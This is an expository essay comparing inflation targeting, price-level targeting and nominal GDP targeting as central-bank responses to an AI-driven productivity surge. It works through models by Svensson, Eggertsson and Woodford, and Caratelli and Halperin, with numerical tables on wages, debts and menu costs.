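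Supporters of inflation targeting acknowledge that uncorrected misses can hurt people with long contracts, but argue that making up for a miss can do more harm, especially when a supply shock caused it. After a single year of 8 percent inflation, a central bank targeting a price level that rises by 2 percent a year would need about three years of zero inflation to return to its path. Supply chains might have recovered by then, and the bank would be holding down demand only to correct an old price rise. markthegraph doubts that any central bank would deliberately do this, so he expects level targets to work only after inflation has been too low, when correcting the miss is easier.

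A productivity surge reverses the problem. In the worked example, the bank with a price-level target needed a burst of spending to get back to its path, while the bank with an inflation target aimed for 2 percent again. If the inflation-targeting bank had mistaken a one-off productivity gain for weak demand, or weak demand for a one-off gain, the error wouldn't have added to what it had to do later.

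This defence is strongest when inflation misses the target in both directions. In the 25 years before the pandemic, Canadian inflation averaged very close to 2 percent without any rule for making up misses, because high and low years roughly cancelled out. A long AI surge could push inflation below target year after year. Macklem warned in 2014 that the longer inflation stays low, the more likely people are to lower their expectations. An inflation targeter cannot hold those expectations up by promising higher inflation later.

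### Where the regime stands now

The Fed, the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan all aim for 2 percent inflation, and many smaller central banks have similar targets. The ECB confirmed its target in a review in June 2025. The Fed kept its target that August but dropped average inflation targeting, a policy it had adopted in 2020 that partly promised to make up for low inflation.

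In November 2026, Canada's government and central bank finished their latest review and kept the inflation target at 2 percent, the midpoint of a 1 to 3 percent range, from January 2027 to December 2031. BNN Bloomberg's *Bank of Canada Governor will not review 2% inflation target next year* (2025) reported that Governor Macklem had ruled out a different number well before the review ended, because the existing one had helped to anchor expectations. According to the Bank of Canada's *Renewing Canada’s monetary policy framework*, the bank's researchers concentrated instead on how to respond to more frequent supply shocks, how to measure underlying inflation and how housing costs affect it. They worried mainly about supply shocks that raise inflation.

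## The case for price-level targeting

When inflation stays below target, a central bank that targets inflation has only its reputation to stop people from expecting low inflation to last. A central bank that targets the price level has also promised to make up the shortfall. If people believe that promise, it affects their spending before the bank changes its interest rate.

### A promise about later prices

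Suppose the policy rate is zero and the price level is 1 percent below a path that rises by 2 percent a year. Under inflation targeting, people expect 2 percent inflation, so the real interest rate is −2 percent. Under price-level targeting, if the central bank intends to return to its path within a year, people expect about 3 percent inflation, which lowers the real rate to −3 percent without a cut in the policy rate. Firms that expect higher prices next year also have less reason to cut their own prices now, so the shortfall ends up smaller. After a burst of high inflation, price-level targeting leads people to expect low inflation, which raises the real rate, and firms hold back their price increases.

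Supporters also value price-level targeting because it makes the real value of long contracts more predictable. If yearly misses under inflation targeting are typically about one percentage point and unrelated to one another, the price level after 30 years will typically be 5 or 6 percent away from what a borrower and lender expected. Under price-level targeting, it will be only about 1 percent away. Svensson (1996), in *Price Level Targeting vs. Inflation Targeting*, likens a drifting price level to a metre that shrinks by a random amount every year. People could cope by carrying a card of conversion factors, but nobody would choose such a system. He concedes that economists have hardly begun to measure how much harm the drift does.

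### Svensson's free lunch

In the 1990s most economists thought that this long-run certainty came at a price. A bank that has to follow high inflation with low inflation seems bound to make inflation, and probably output, more variable from year to year. Svensson's paper, published in its final form in 1999, showed that the opposite can happen. His model has a Phillips curve for employment, measured relative to its natural level:

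employment now = ρ × employment last period + α × (inflation − expected inflation) + supply shock

Here ρ measures how persistent employment is, and α measures how strongly it responds to surprise inflation. The bank can't commit in advance, so in each period it picks the inflation rate that looks best given what people already expect.

With an inflation target, such a bank raises inflation when employment is low, so inflation depends on the level of employment. With a price-level target, it raises the price level instead, so inflation depends on the change in employment. The variance of the change is 2 × (1 − ρ) times the variance of the level. If ρ is 0.8, the variance of inflation is only 40 percent of what it would be under an inflation target, while the variance of employment is unchanged. Even a society that cares about inflation and not the price level would then do better to give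 its central bank a price-level target, which is the "free lunch" in the paper's subtitle.

Svensson's result requires ρ, the persistence of employment, to exceed one half. If employment is less persistent, price-level targeting can make inflation more variable, as the conventional view held. Errors in controlling prices raise the required persistence, because the bank has to reverse each one. People must also understand the regime well enough to form the right expectations. Svensson assumes that shocks are temporary and that employment always returns to the same natural level, so his result covers the ordinary disturbances that would hit an economy during an AI surge, but not a lasting rise in productivity.

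### Commitment when interest rates can't fall

The best-known argument for a price-level target is based on the effective lower bound. Eggertsson and Woodford (2003) developed it in *The Zero Bound on Interest Rates and Optimal Monetary Policy*, using a New Keynesian model with Calvo pricing. In their experiment, r* unexpectedly drops to −2 percent, and each quarter it has a one-in-ten chance of returning to its normal 4 percent. A central bank that aims for zero inflation cuts its rate to zero, but people expect prices to fall, so the real rate is still too high. Output falls 14 percent below potential, and prices fall at an annual rate of 10 percent.

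The bank does far better if it commits to keeping its rate at zero for some time after r* has recovered. In one case r* stays negative for 15 quarters, and the best policy is to hold the rate at zero for five more. This causes a small boom and some inflation at the end. People anticipate the boom, so they expect higher incomes and lower real rates for years ahead. They therefore spend more while the rate is stuck at zero, which prevents most of the slump.

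The bank doesn't need a complicated plan to achieve this. Eggertsson and Woodford propose a target for the price level adjusted for the output gap:

price level + φ × output gap = target path

Both terms are in percent, and φ is the weight on the gap. With the loss under a zero inflation target set to 100, the loss is less than 0.1 under a fixed target for this adjusted price level, 24 under a 1 percent inflation target, and 32 under a 2 percent inflation target.

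The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of the price-level target. A 2 percent inflation target avoids the slump in this experiment, because a zero policy rate then gives a real rate of −2 percent, which is what the economy needs. Nearly all of the inflation target's loss arises because the model treats steady 2 percent inflation as harmful. The experiment also assumes that everybody believes the bank. Still, price-level targeting has a practical advantage in an AI boom, because the bank can follow it without estimating r*. If r* falls further, prices fall short by more, and the promised recovery is larger.

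Bernanke, the former Fed chairman, proposed a temporary version of price-level targeting in 2017. The Fed would keep its 2 percent inflation target, but after cutting its interest rate to zero, it would not raise the rate until inflation had averaged at least 2 percent since the rate reached zero. Brainard (2017), then a Fed governor, replied in *Rethinking Monetary Policy in a New Normal* that the approach was elegant and straightforward to communicate, though she also saw complications. Under Bernanke's version, a productivity surge that began with interest rates well above zero would create no shortfall to make up, so the Fed would treat low inflation as any inflation targeter does.

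### What central banks have done

Sweden is the only country known to have adopted an explicit price-level target. It left the gold standard in September 1931 and announced that it would preserve the krona's domestic purchasing power, which meant a flat path for consumer prices. Swedish prices stayed roughly stable while US prices fell steeply. But Sweden tied the krona to the pound in 1933, so the policy lasted less than two years, and the central bank never had to bring prices back to the target path after a large miss.

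The Bank of Canada studied price-level targeting more thoroughly than anyone else. It made the idea a main subject of its research after renewing its inflation target in 2006, and in 2011 it decided against the change. The benefits in its models depended on households and firms looking ahead, understanding the new regime and trusting the Bank to follow through, and the Bank doubted that enough Canadians would. It compared the alternatives again before the 2021 renewal and kept its inflation target.

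In 2020 the Fed adopted average inflation targeting, under which it would follow a long period of inflation below 2 percent with a period moderately above it. *The Next Strategy Reviews* (Cochrane, 2025) calls this a one-sided step towards a price-level target, because the Fed showed no inclination to follow high inflation with low. The Fed had designed the policy for a world in which interest rates would often be stuck at zero, but inflation soon rose to 8 percent. Athanasios Orphanides, a former Fed economist who spoke on the same panel as Cochrane, argues that the Fed was trapped by its own guidance about future rates. It held its rate at zero until March 2022, by which time the one-year real rate had fallen below −4 percent.

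That episode counts more against a one-sided promise than against price-level targeting itself. Under a two-sided target, rising prices would soon have made up any earlier shortfall and required the Fed to tighten. In August 2025, the Fed removed the commitment to overshoot after a shortfall from its *Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2026), which the policy committee reaffirmed in January.

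### An AI surge under a price-level target

In the worked example, a central bank that missed the first year of the surge left prices 3 percent below the target path and needed 5 percent inflation the next year to return to it.

The reflation would help borrowers by taking back the windfall that the unexpected fall in prices gave to lenders. It would also help employers who can't cut money wages. Suppose AI lowers the market value of translators' work by 5 percent relative to the average job. In the reflation year, average pay rises by 9.7 percent, so translators can still get a raise of about 4 percent. On the fixed NGDP path, average pay rises by only 3.5 percent, so employers would have to cut translators' money wages by nearly 2 percent.

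The drawback is that the bank has to push up spending in the middle of a boom. Its policy rate might not look low. If r* has risen to 3 percent and people expect 5 percent inflation, a neutral policy rate is 8 percent, and any rate below that stimulates spending. The amount of overheating depends on whether people believe the bank will meet its target. If they do, firms raise prices largely because they expect others to. Otherwise, the bank has to create the extra inflation through excess demand alone. On the higher of Macklem's two Canadian estimates, three extra points of inflation would then require output about 10 percent above potential, which is hardly possible.

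A negative supply shock causes the opposite problem. Suppose output falls by 1 percent in a year because of a power shortage, instead of growing by 2 percent, while spending still grows by 4 percent. Inflation is then about 5 percent. If real growth returns to 2 percent the next year, a bank with a price-level target and a one-year deadline has to make prices fall by 1 percent, so it can let spending grow by only 1 percent. Average hourly pay would then rise by about 0.5 percent, and many employers would need to cut wages.

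Eggertsson and Woodford's adjustment makes both results less extreme. With a weight of 1 on the output gap, a bank facing the power shortage could leave prices 1.5 percent above the path while output was 1.5 percent below potential, so inflation in the second year would be about 0.5 percent instead of −1 percent. After the missed productivity gain, output 1 percent above potential would offset part of the shortfall in prices, so 4 percent inflation would be enough instead of 5. The price level still returns to its path when the output gap closes, but the bank doesn't have to force it back while output is far from potential.

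A weight of 1 also brings the rule close to an NGDP level target. In logarithms, nominal GDP is the price level plus real output, so the bank is in effect targeting a level of total spending that rises with target inflation and potential growth. Woodford, in *Monetary Policy Targets After the Crisis*, recommends an NGDP path as a simpler version of the gap-adjusted target. The two coincide only if potential output follows a predictable trend, as Eggertsson and Woodford point out, and in an AI surge it doesn't. Their model also implies a weight well below 1. For instance, if a firm loses 8 percent of its sales when it raises its price by 1 percent, the weight should be one eighth.

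The bank's estimate of potential output then matters a great deal. In the surprise year of the worked example, output grew by 5 percent, but the bank thought capacity had grown by only 2 percent. It would have measured a positive output gap of 3 percent, which offsets the 3 percent shortfall in prices when the weight on the gap is 1. Like a bank with a fixed NGDP path, it would have seen nothing to correct. Once it learned that capacity had grown by 5 percent, the measured gap would disappear and it would have to make up the whole price shortfall. With a weight of one eighth, the mistaken gap would have offset less than half a percentage point of the shortfall.

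### Whether anyone would believe it

A central bank's promise to make up for low inflation with higher inflation later helps during a slump, but keeping it afterward does harm. Once the slump has ended, a bank that looks only at the future would rather aim for 2 percent inflation than create the extra inflation it promised. People can foresee this, so the promise may fail to raise inflation expectations during the slump, when the bank needs it to.

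Eggertsson and Woodford argue that a central bank can build credibility by reversing small misses in ordinary years, long before interest rates reach the lower bound. Woodford adds that a published price-level path gives people a reason to expect low interest rates later. A forecast of low rates alone might only persuade people that the economy will stay weak, which would lead them to spend less. The path also shows where the extra inflation will stop.

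The promise can have some effect even if not everyone understands it. *Monetary Policy Strategies for a Low Rate Environment* (2019) distinguishes an economy in which everybody knows and believes the rule from one in which only investors do. In the second, bond yields, share prices and the exchange rate respond to the promise, but households and firms don't change their inflation forecasts. Long-term borrowing gets cheaper, while wages and prices are set much as before. This would be little help to a central bank that wanted 5 percent inflation from an economy already at full capacity.

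The reply is therefore most convincing for small misses and for slumps. In an AI surge, the target's first serious test could be reflation during a boom, before the bank had any record of keeping its promises. The Fed's current leadership also seems unlikely to rely on promises about later policy. In June 2026 its chairman opened a review that could change how the Fed makes decisions and communicates (The Straits Times, *Warsh kicks off new Fed era with sweeping review*, 2026). He strictly avoided forward guidance at his first press conference (Campbell, *'We have a task force for that'*, 2026).

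A central bank that adopted the target would also have to decide where its path begins. Warsh (2026), in *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement*, said in October that American inflation had been above the Fed's objective for close to six years, despite strong productivity growth. Six years of inflation at just 3 percent would put the price level 6 percent above a path rising by 2 percent a year. If the Fed started a new path from today's prices, it would leave those misses uncorrected while promising to correct future ones. If it started from the price level of six years ago, it would have to hold inflation below 2 percent for years, but an AI surge would make that much easier. With output growing by 5 percent and spending by 4, as in the worked example, prices would return to the old path in about two years, and the Fed would not need to reflate in response to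 the productivity gain until then.

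## The case for targeting nominal GDP and letting prices fall

A central bank with a price-level target has to undo the fall in prices that a productivity surge causes. Supporters of a nominal GDP target would accept the lower prices as long as total spending stays on its path. They disagree about how fast spending should grow, and therefore how far prices should fall.

The table applies four versions of the idea to the worked example, in which AI raises real growth to 5 percent a year while hours worked grow by 0.5 percent. It also assumes that the capital stock grows by 4 percent a year and that workers receive a steady 60 percent of national income.

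| Rule | NGDP growth, % a year | Inflation, % a year | Hourly money wages, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity norm, labour version | 0.5 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| Productivity norm, TFP version | 1.9 | −3.0 | 1.4 |
| Fixed NGDP path | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.5 |
| NGDP path equal to potential growth plus 2% inflation | 7.1 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

Real wages rise by about 4.5 percent a year in every row. The last row matches inflation targeting, so an economist can favour an NGDP target without wanting prices to fall.

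### Selgin's productivity norm

George Selgin argued in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that prices should fall when productivity is rising. Under his productivity norm, firms whose costs fall cut their prices, and the central bank does not create extra spending to offset the cuts.

In the labour-productivity version, spending grows only as fast as hours worked. Average hourly pay stays flat, and prices fall as fast as output per hour rises. In the total-factor-productivity (TFP) version, spending grows as fast as a weighted average of labour and capital, so hourly pay can rise as workers get more equipment. The choice matters most during an investment boom, because growth that comes from installing more servers is not a gain in TFP. If data-centre construction made the capital stock grow by 8 percent a year instead of 4, spending would grow by 3.5 percent under the TFP version, and prices would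 fall by 1.4 percent a year, compared with 4.3 percent under the labour version.

Selgin's followers see falling prices as the way productivity gains reach everyone. Beckworth told Jang that this is simpler than taxing AI companies and handing out the money, because it needs no extra layer of redistribution. But real wages come out the same under every rule in the table, so the average worker gets no more from falling prices than from the other rules. The people who do gain are those whose money incomes don't keep up with total spending. A retired person with a fixed annuity, for example, gains from lower prices just as the lender in the worked example did.

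Jang points out that the gains reach consumers only if firms compete. A single AI company that dominated many industries could keep its prices up as its costs fell. With total spending on a fixed path, customers could not then buy the extra output, and if wages were slow to fall, some workers would lose their jobs. Cheaper goods also do little to help people who have lost their income.

Selgin's other main argument concerns credit. Jang explains that a central bank has to create money to keep prices from falling while productivity rises. This money enters the economy through lending and pushes interest rates below their natural level, so firms start projects that are profitable only while borrowing is cheap. This argument conflicts with the simplest New Keynesian model, in which steady inflation means that the real interest rate equals r*. The disagreement is largely about wages. If wages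 lag behind spending, profits rise temporarily and firms may invest as if the high returns were permanent. If wages keep pace with spending, it is harder to see why steady inflation would cause a credit boom.

### Money to meet payrolls and debts

Sumner bases his case on wage and loan contracts. Employers pay wages out of money revenue, and borrowers repay debts out of money income. Few of these contracts adjust when revenue falls short, so a drop in total spending leads to layoffs and defaults. Inflation is a poor guide to this danger. In mid-2008 American inflation rose sharply while NGDP growth slowed, and Sumner thinks the slowdown was the better sign that the Fed was doing too little to prevent a severe recession. An AI surge could make the two measures diverge more benignly. If prices fall by 1 percent while spending grows by 4 percent, the average firm has no more trouble meeting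 its payroll than before.

He also expects a level target to prevent many of the misses it would otherwise have to correct. If spending drops when a company is halfway through building a factory, the company is more likely to finish if it expects spending to be back on its path by opening day. Likewise, if investors see AI spending running ahead of the path, they expect the central bank to tighten later, so long-term interest rates rise immediately and slow the boom. This is Sumner's answer to the harsh correction that an AI spending boom required in the worked example. Like price-level targeting, it depends on investors believing that the central bank will make the correction.

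Sumner notes that nominal interest rates often follow NGDP growth more closely than inflation, so falling prices need not push rates towards the lower bound. Suppose r* rises from 1 to 4 percent as real growth goes from 2 to 5 percent. On the fixed NGDP path, inflation falls from 2 to −1 percent, so the neutral policy rate stays at 3 percent. Under a 2 percent inflation target, it rises to 6 percent. But if r* stays at 1 percent despite the faster growth, the neutral rate on the NGDP path drops to zero. Real rates can also be very high when nominal rates are low. Halperin gives the extreme case of a 5 percent nominal rate with 25 percent deflation, which is a real rate of 30 percent.

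Sumner doubts that one American in a hundred understands inflation targeting, though its defenders say voters understand it better than NGDP targeting. He imagines a Fed official telling a town meeting in 2020 that the Fed wanted the cost of living to rise faster than normal. He thinks it would be easier to say that 4 percent growth in Americans' total income keeps the economy healthy. In an AI boom, a central bank with an inflation target would have to explain why it was stopping technology from making things cheaper. A central bank with an NGDP path would have to explain why pay rises stayed at 3.5 percent while output soared, which might be no more popular.

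Peter Ireland, a Boston College economist, supports the same target for monetarist reasons in *Finishing the Job, Risks Ahead* (Levy, 2025). Monetarists explain spending by the quantity of money, using the equation

M × V = P × Y

M is the money supply and V is its velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar pays for final output. If velocity were constant, steady money growth would produce steady spending. But velocity varies, so Ireland would target spending directly and adjust the money supply to offset those changes.

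He also distrusts the Phillips curve. In the 2010s American unemployment fell to historic lows without bringing inflation back to 2 percent, and after 2022 inflation came down without the large rise in unemployment that the curve predicts. A central bank that targets NGDP doesn't need the curve. Beckworth and Joshua Hendrickson tested this advantage in *Nominal GDP Targeting and the Taylor Rule on an Even Playing Field* (2020), using a New Keynesian model in which the central bank misjudges the output gap. Both inflation and the output gap were steadier under an NGDP rule than under a Taylor rule. An AI surge would make the gap especially hard to judge.

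Ireland adds that supply shocks have little effect on the sum of inflation and real growth, but he means temporary shocks, not a long AI surge.

### Whether the path should move with potential growth

Beckworth's example of 6 percent real growth on a 4 percent nominal GDP path comes from "The Fed's Hidden Powers and Its AI Future", a September post on his newsletter, *Macroeconomic Policy Nexus* (Beckworth, 2025). Keeping inflation at 2 percent in that economy would require spending to grow by about 8 percent, and he thinks the necessary monetary expansion could cause asset bubbles.

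His advice for the present is milder. When he interviewed Halperin for the Mercatus Center, he suggested that the Fed keep its inflation target and use nominal GDP as a cross-check. The Fed would estimate potential GDP, add 2 percent inflation and respond if spending stayed above or below that benchmark. In his AI example, though, the Fed would then accept spending growth of 8 percent instead of 4. A central bank that took both pieces of advice would need to decide in advance when to stop raising the benchmark.

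A fixed path might also leave the central bank at the lower bound if r* failed to rise with growth. Beckworth (2020) proposed giving the Fed limited access to a standing fiscal facility when it can't cut rates further, so that the government would in effect help it return spending to its path.

Michael Woodford is the best-known academic supporter of an NGDP path, but his 2012 paper for the Fed's Jackson Hole conference accepted it only as a workable substitute for a gap-adjusted price-level target. The gap-adjusted target, with a 2 percent inflation path, would let spending grow by about 7 percent a year if potential output grew by 5 percent. A fixed 4 percent path would then be a poor substitute, so his endorsement supports the last row of the table rather than letting prices fall.

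No central bank had adopted any version of nominal GDP targeting when Sumner wrote in late 2024. The Fed's current review gives supporters a chance to make their case. One of its five task forces covers the inflation framework and another covers productivity and employment (Kedia 2026, *A Reform Roadmap for the Fed's Task Forces*). Using nominal GDP as a cross-check would be easier than adopting it as a new target. It would also fit Lenzu's view that AI requires central banks to recalibrate their methods but not to redefine their objectives.

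### How a steady NGDP path shares growth between borrowers and lenders

Another argument for stable spending holds even if every price and wage adjusts immediately. *Like a Good Neighbor* (Evan Koenig, 2013) and *Debt and Incomplete Financial Markets* (Kevin Sheedy, 2014) developed versions of it, and James Bullard, a former president of the St. Louis Fed, has championed it.

A mortgage fixes the borrower's payments in money for decades, but nobody knows how fast incomes will grow over that time. If borrower and lender both dislike risk, they would do well to share good and bad surprises, for instance by making each payment a fixed percentage of national income. Hardly any lender offers such a loan. A central bank can give ordinary loans much the same effect. Write D for the money payment and N for nominal GDP. The payment buys D ÷ P worth of goods, and P equals N ÷ Y, so

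real value of the payment = D × Y ÷ N

If the central bank keeps nominal GDP on its expected path, the real value of a fixed nominal debt payment rises and falls in proportion to real output. Keeping the price level on its expected path instead fixes the payment's real value, so the borrower bears the whole gain or loss when real output differs from what was expected.

Suppose a homeowner expects to earn $60,000 next year and owes $15,000 in mortgage payments to a retired lender who lives on them. Real incomes across the economy then turn out 10 percent higher or lower than expected. The last two columns show purchasing power, measured at the prices both people expected.

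| Real incomes | What the bank keeps on its path | Homeowner's money income | Payment as share of income | Homeowner can buy, after payment | Lender can buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Either | $60,000 | 25% | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| 10% higher | Price level | $66,000 | 23% | $51,000 (+13%) | $15,000 (0%) |
| 10% higher | NGDP | $60,000 | 25% | $49,500 (+10%) | $16,500 (+10%) |
| 10% lower | Price level | $54,000 | 28% | $39,000 (−13%) | $15,000 (0%) |
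| 10% lower | NGDP | $60,000 | 25% | $40,500 (−10%) | $13,500 (−10%) |

If the central bank keeps NGDP on its path, the homeowner's and the lender's living standards both rise or fall by 10 percent. The mortgage payment stays at a quarter of the homeowner's income, which makes default less likely in a bad year. If it keeps prices on their path instead, the homeowner's living standard rises or falls by 13 percent while the lender's doesn't change. Sheedy concludes that NGDP should carry substantial weight in policy even when sticky prices give the central bank a reason to stabilise inflation.

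The argument concerns surprises, so it gives no reason to prefer a nominal GDP path that grows 4 percent a year to one that grows 2 or 7 percent. It does require the central bank to keep to the path people expected when they signed their loan contracts. If the bank raised its path halfway through an AI surge, borrowers would gain unexpectedly at their lenders' expense.

Equal sharing is also less attractive if the lender already owns AI shares, or if the homeowner doesn't get an average share of the gains. Suppose AI raises average real income by 10 percent but leaves this homeowner earning 20 percent less than workers who used to earn the same. If NGDP stays on its path, the homeowner earns $48,000 and spends 31 percent of it on the mortgage. If prices stay on their path instead, the homeowner earns $52,800 and spends 28 percent. Higher inflation would help this borrower, but it would help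 borrowers who did well from AI at least as much.

### Halperin's "eclectically optimal" policy

In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin says that research on sticky wages, slow-moving information and debts fixed in money terms all supports something like NGDP targeting. His own research with Caratelli supports it when prices are costly to change. In each case, inflation should be low when productivity grows quickly and high when it grows slowly. He calls this policy "eclectically optimal" because it does well from several theoretical perspectives. He credits *Less Than Zero* with anticipating the results on information, debt and prices decades before other economists formalised them.

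Sumner (2026), in *Basil Halperin on eclectically optimal policy*, compares Halperin to Bennett McCallum, who first proposed NGDP targeting around 1980. Both look for a policy that performs reasonably well in many models, since nobody knows which model is right. This is a sensible way to choose under uncertainty, but it doesn't settle how much prices should fall, because, as Halperin acknowledges, each friction implies a slightly different best policy. Counting frictions doesn't help either without knowing their size. If Calvo-style price stickiness did more damage than all the other frictions combined, inflation targeting would still be the better choice.

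AI could change which frictions matter. Shops are adopting electronic shelf labels that make prices easier to change, and Halperin speculates that AI agents might do people's shopping for them. Beckworth, his host, expects people to keep thinking in money terms and borrowing in fixed amounts. If prices became flexible while wages and debts stayed rigid, the case for stabilising spending would get stronger.

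Halperin is much more cautious than Selgin's followers about what this can achieve. He thinks monetary policy can avoid making an AI transition worse, but that governments should use taxes and public spending to spread the gains. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, a 2026 Bank of Canada paper, supports him by pointing out that monetary policy works through total demand and can't treat sectors differently.

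Avoiding harm may still require substantial action. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) describes how automation could cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend most of what they earn. In its model, expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. A central bank with an NGDP path would start to ease as soon as spending fell below it, though easing alone would not restore the workers' share of income. Halperin has been writing "Optimal Monetary Policy for the Singularity", which in March 2026 he hoped to release that summer. The paper deals partly with the danger of setting interest rates too low or too high when r* rises quickly.

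### When AI changes what GDP is made of

GDP may seem an odd thing to stabilise when AI is changing what people buy. The economist Ben Jones, quoted in *On not feeling the AGI*, notes that farming fell from about half of GDP to a couple of percent because farmers became so productive that food got cheap. Trammell (2026) argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that technology could accelerate by many orders of magnitude without changing real GDP growth much.

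These are problems with measuring real GDP, which an NGDP target doesn't require. If AI makes a $1,000 legal service twice as good and statisticians miss the improvement, they overstate the price level and understate real output by the same proportion, so nominal GDP is still correct. An inflation target is more exposed to the error because the central bank would be targeting an overstated price index. If Trammell is right, the choice of target might also matter less than it seems, because measured real growth would stay near normal and a fixed NGDP path would produce close to 2 percent measured inflation.

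One supporter, writing in a discussion on the economist Marcus Nunes's blog, argues that relative prices, including pay in the AI sector, can adjust while total spending stays on a stable path. In this view, nobody can calculate the ideal growth of spending for a particular quarter, so it is better to announce a path and keep to it.

A very fast build-out would weaken that argument. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. If AI investment started at 2 percent of nominal GDP and grew at that pace, a 4 percent path for nominal GDP would let spending on everything else grow by only 1.2 percent in the first year and require it to shrink by 2.6 percent in the second. Employers outside the AI sector would have less revenue to pay their workers, which is what Sumner wants the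 target to prevent. Imports would reduce this effect, because GDP excludes the value of foreign-made chips. The central bank could also target a narrower total, such as consumer spending, an option Beckworth mentions. That would protect other businesses from the build-out, but the bank would have no direct reason to respond if AI investment collapsed.

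## Which prices are costly to change

Steady inflation is the best response to a productivity surge in a model where every firm's costs fall by the same percentage. If AI's gains are uneven, some prices will have to fall relative to the rest. The firms charging those prices can cut them, or all the other firms can raise theirs, and the central bank's target largely determines which happens. The better choice depends on what it costs to change a price.

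### One productive firm in a town of 100

In his Mercatus Center interview, Halperin imagines a town with 100 firms, one of which becomes more productive. Suppose every firm pays $20 an hour, makes 10 units an hour and charges its unit labour cost of $2, and households spend equally on each firm's product. One firm then adopts AI and makes 20 units an hour, so its product should cost half as much as the others.

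| | Before | Bank keeps the price level steady | Bank keeps wages steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly wage | $20.00 | $20.14 | $20.00 |
| AI firm's price | $2.00 | $1.007 | $1.00 |
| Price at the other 99 firms | $2.00 | $2.014 | $2.00 |
| Average price (geometric) | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.986 |
| Firms that change their price | – | 100 | 1 |

Both policies leave the AI firm's product at half the price of the others, and an hour's pay buys the same amount under each. But keeping the price level steady requires the 99 firms with unchanged technology to raise their prices by 0.7 percent to offset the AI firm's price cut.

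Caratelli and Halperin build this idea into a model with many sectors and menu costs. A firm that changes its price has to hire some extra hours of labour, whatever the size of the change, so people work more without producing anything more to consume. The central bank controls the money supply, M, and three equations connect it to prices:

P × C = M

W = M

marginal cost = W ÷ A

C is real consumption, which equals output in this model, so the first equation makes M equal to nominal GDP. The second follows from how households weigh pay against leisure, and makes the money wage, W, move one for one with M. Wages are fully flexible. In the third equation, A is output per hour, which differs between sectors. A firm that resets its price sets it equal to marginal cost, because a subsidy cancels the usual markup.

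In these equations, the other 99 firms' costs change only if W does, because their A hasn't changed. W changes only if the central bank changes M, so if it holds M constant, those firms have no reason to change their prices. The AI firm's A has doubled, so it halves its price. Output rises, the price level falls and total spending doesn't change. In this simple version, nominal wage targeting and NGDP targeting are the same policy.

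In their slides, Caratelli and Halperin compare the possible outcomes with an economy in which price changes are free. The town loses 100 menu costs if every firm changes its price, 99 if only the unaffected firms do, and one if only the AI firm does. If no firm changes its price, the town pays no menu costs, but the AI firm's product stays too expensive and people buy too little of it. Even so, this is the best outcome when the productivity gain is small. If a price change costs a firm 1 percent of its revenue over the period in question, their formulas imply that output per hour has to rise by about 16 percent before changing the price is worthwhile. The threshold is lower for a gain that lasts longer.

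A central bank could not easily get 99 firms to raise their prices by 0.7 percent, because few would pay a menu cost for such a small change. Caratelli and Halperin avoid this problem by assuming that a planner can make firms change their prices. The example is more realistic when AI affects a larger part of the economy. If 20 of the 100 firms doubled their output per hour, wages would have to rise by 15 percent to keep the price level steady, and the other 80 firms would have good reason to raise their prices by the same amount.

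### Why Calvo pricing gives the opposite answer

Under Calvo pricing, changing a price is free, and the harm comes from firms stuck with an outdated price. This harm grows roughly with the square of the gap between old and new prices, so many small gaps are better than a few large ones. If the central bank lets wages rise a little, firms in the AI sector want a smaller price cut, which narrows the widest gaps. It also creates small gaps in every other sector, but these do less harm.

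The table shows the two kinds of harm in an economy with ten equal sectors when costs fall by 10 percent in one, five or all of them. The harm under Calvo pricing is the sum of the squared price changes that firms in each sector want to make. With one affected sector and a steady price level, for example, wages rise by 1 percent, so firms in that sector want to cut their prices by 9 percent and firms in the other nine want to raise theirs by 1 percent. The squares add up to 81 + 9 = 90.

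| Sectors affected | Calvo harm, steady wages | Calvo harm, steady price level | Sectors that change prices, steady wages | Sectors that change prices, steady price level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 100 | 90 | 1 | 10 |
| 5 of 10 | 500 | 250 | 5 | 10 |
| 10 of 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Under Calvo pricing, a steady price level always does less harm than steady wages, but only a tenth less when AI affects a single sector. Under menu costs, a steady price level in that case requires ten times as many price changes as steady wages. As AI spreads to more sectors, the advantage of steady wages under menu costs shrinks, and the advantage of a steady price level under Calvo pricing grows. When every sector gains equally, a steady price level is best on both measures.

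The disagreement is about how the cost of changing a price depends on the size of the change. In Julio Rotemberg's 1982 model, firms can change their prices whenever they like, but the cost rises with the square of the change. Caratelli and Halperin point out that inflation targeting is also the best policy in that model. Their result therefore depends on the cost being fixed, not just on firms being free to choose when to change a price.

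### How firms actually change prices

A menu-cost model predicts that firms ignore small changes in their costs and respond to large ones. Halperin says that online prices collected by the economist Alberto Cavallo fit this pattern remarkably well. Firms also change prices more often when economic conditions are changing a lot. In the United States, the frequency of price changes more than doubled at the 2022 inflation peak (Karadi, Nakov and colleagues, 2024, *Strike while the Iron is Hot*), whereas under Calvo pricing it would have stayed the same.

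Halperin nevertheless calls the question controversial. The best argument he knows for Calvo pricing is that firms find it costly to check their competitors' prices, so they check on a schedule, perhaps every six months. Lenzu also cites research showing that Calvo pricing is a good approximation when shocks are small. That may be enough for forecasting inflation, but it is less reassuring for choosing between targets, because the two models differ most in how they measure harm. Calvo pricing would also be least accurate for an AI shock large enough to make the choice of target important.

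Caratelli and Halperin know of only three papers that measure menu costs directly:

| Study | Firms | Cost of changing prices, % of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Levy and colleagues (1997) | Five American grocery chains | 0.7 |
| Dutta and colleagues (1999) | A large drugstore chain | 0.6 |
| Zbaracki and colleagues (2004) | An industrial manufacturer | 1.2 |

Levy's team used a stopwatch to time workers replacing price stickers on the shelves. The manufacturer's figure is higher partly because it covers more kinds of cost. These sums are large, but they come from a handful of firms, are more than 20 years old, and leave out costs that are hard to measure, such as customers' dislike of price changes.

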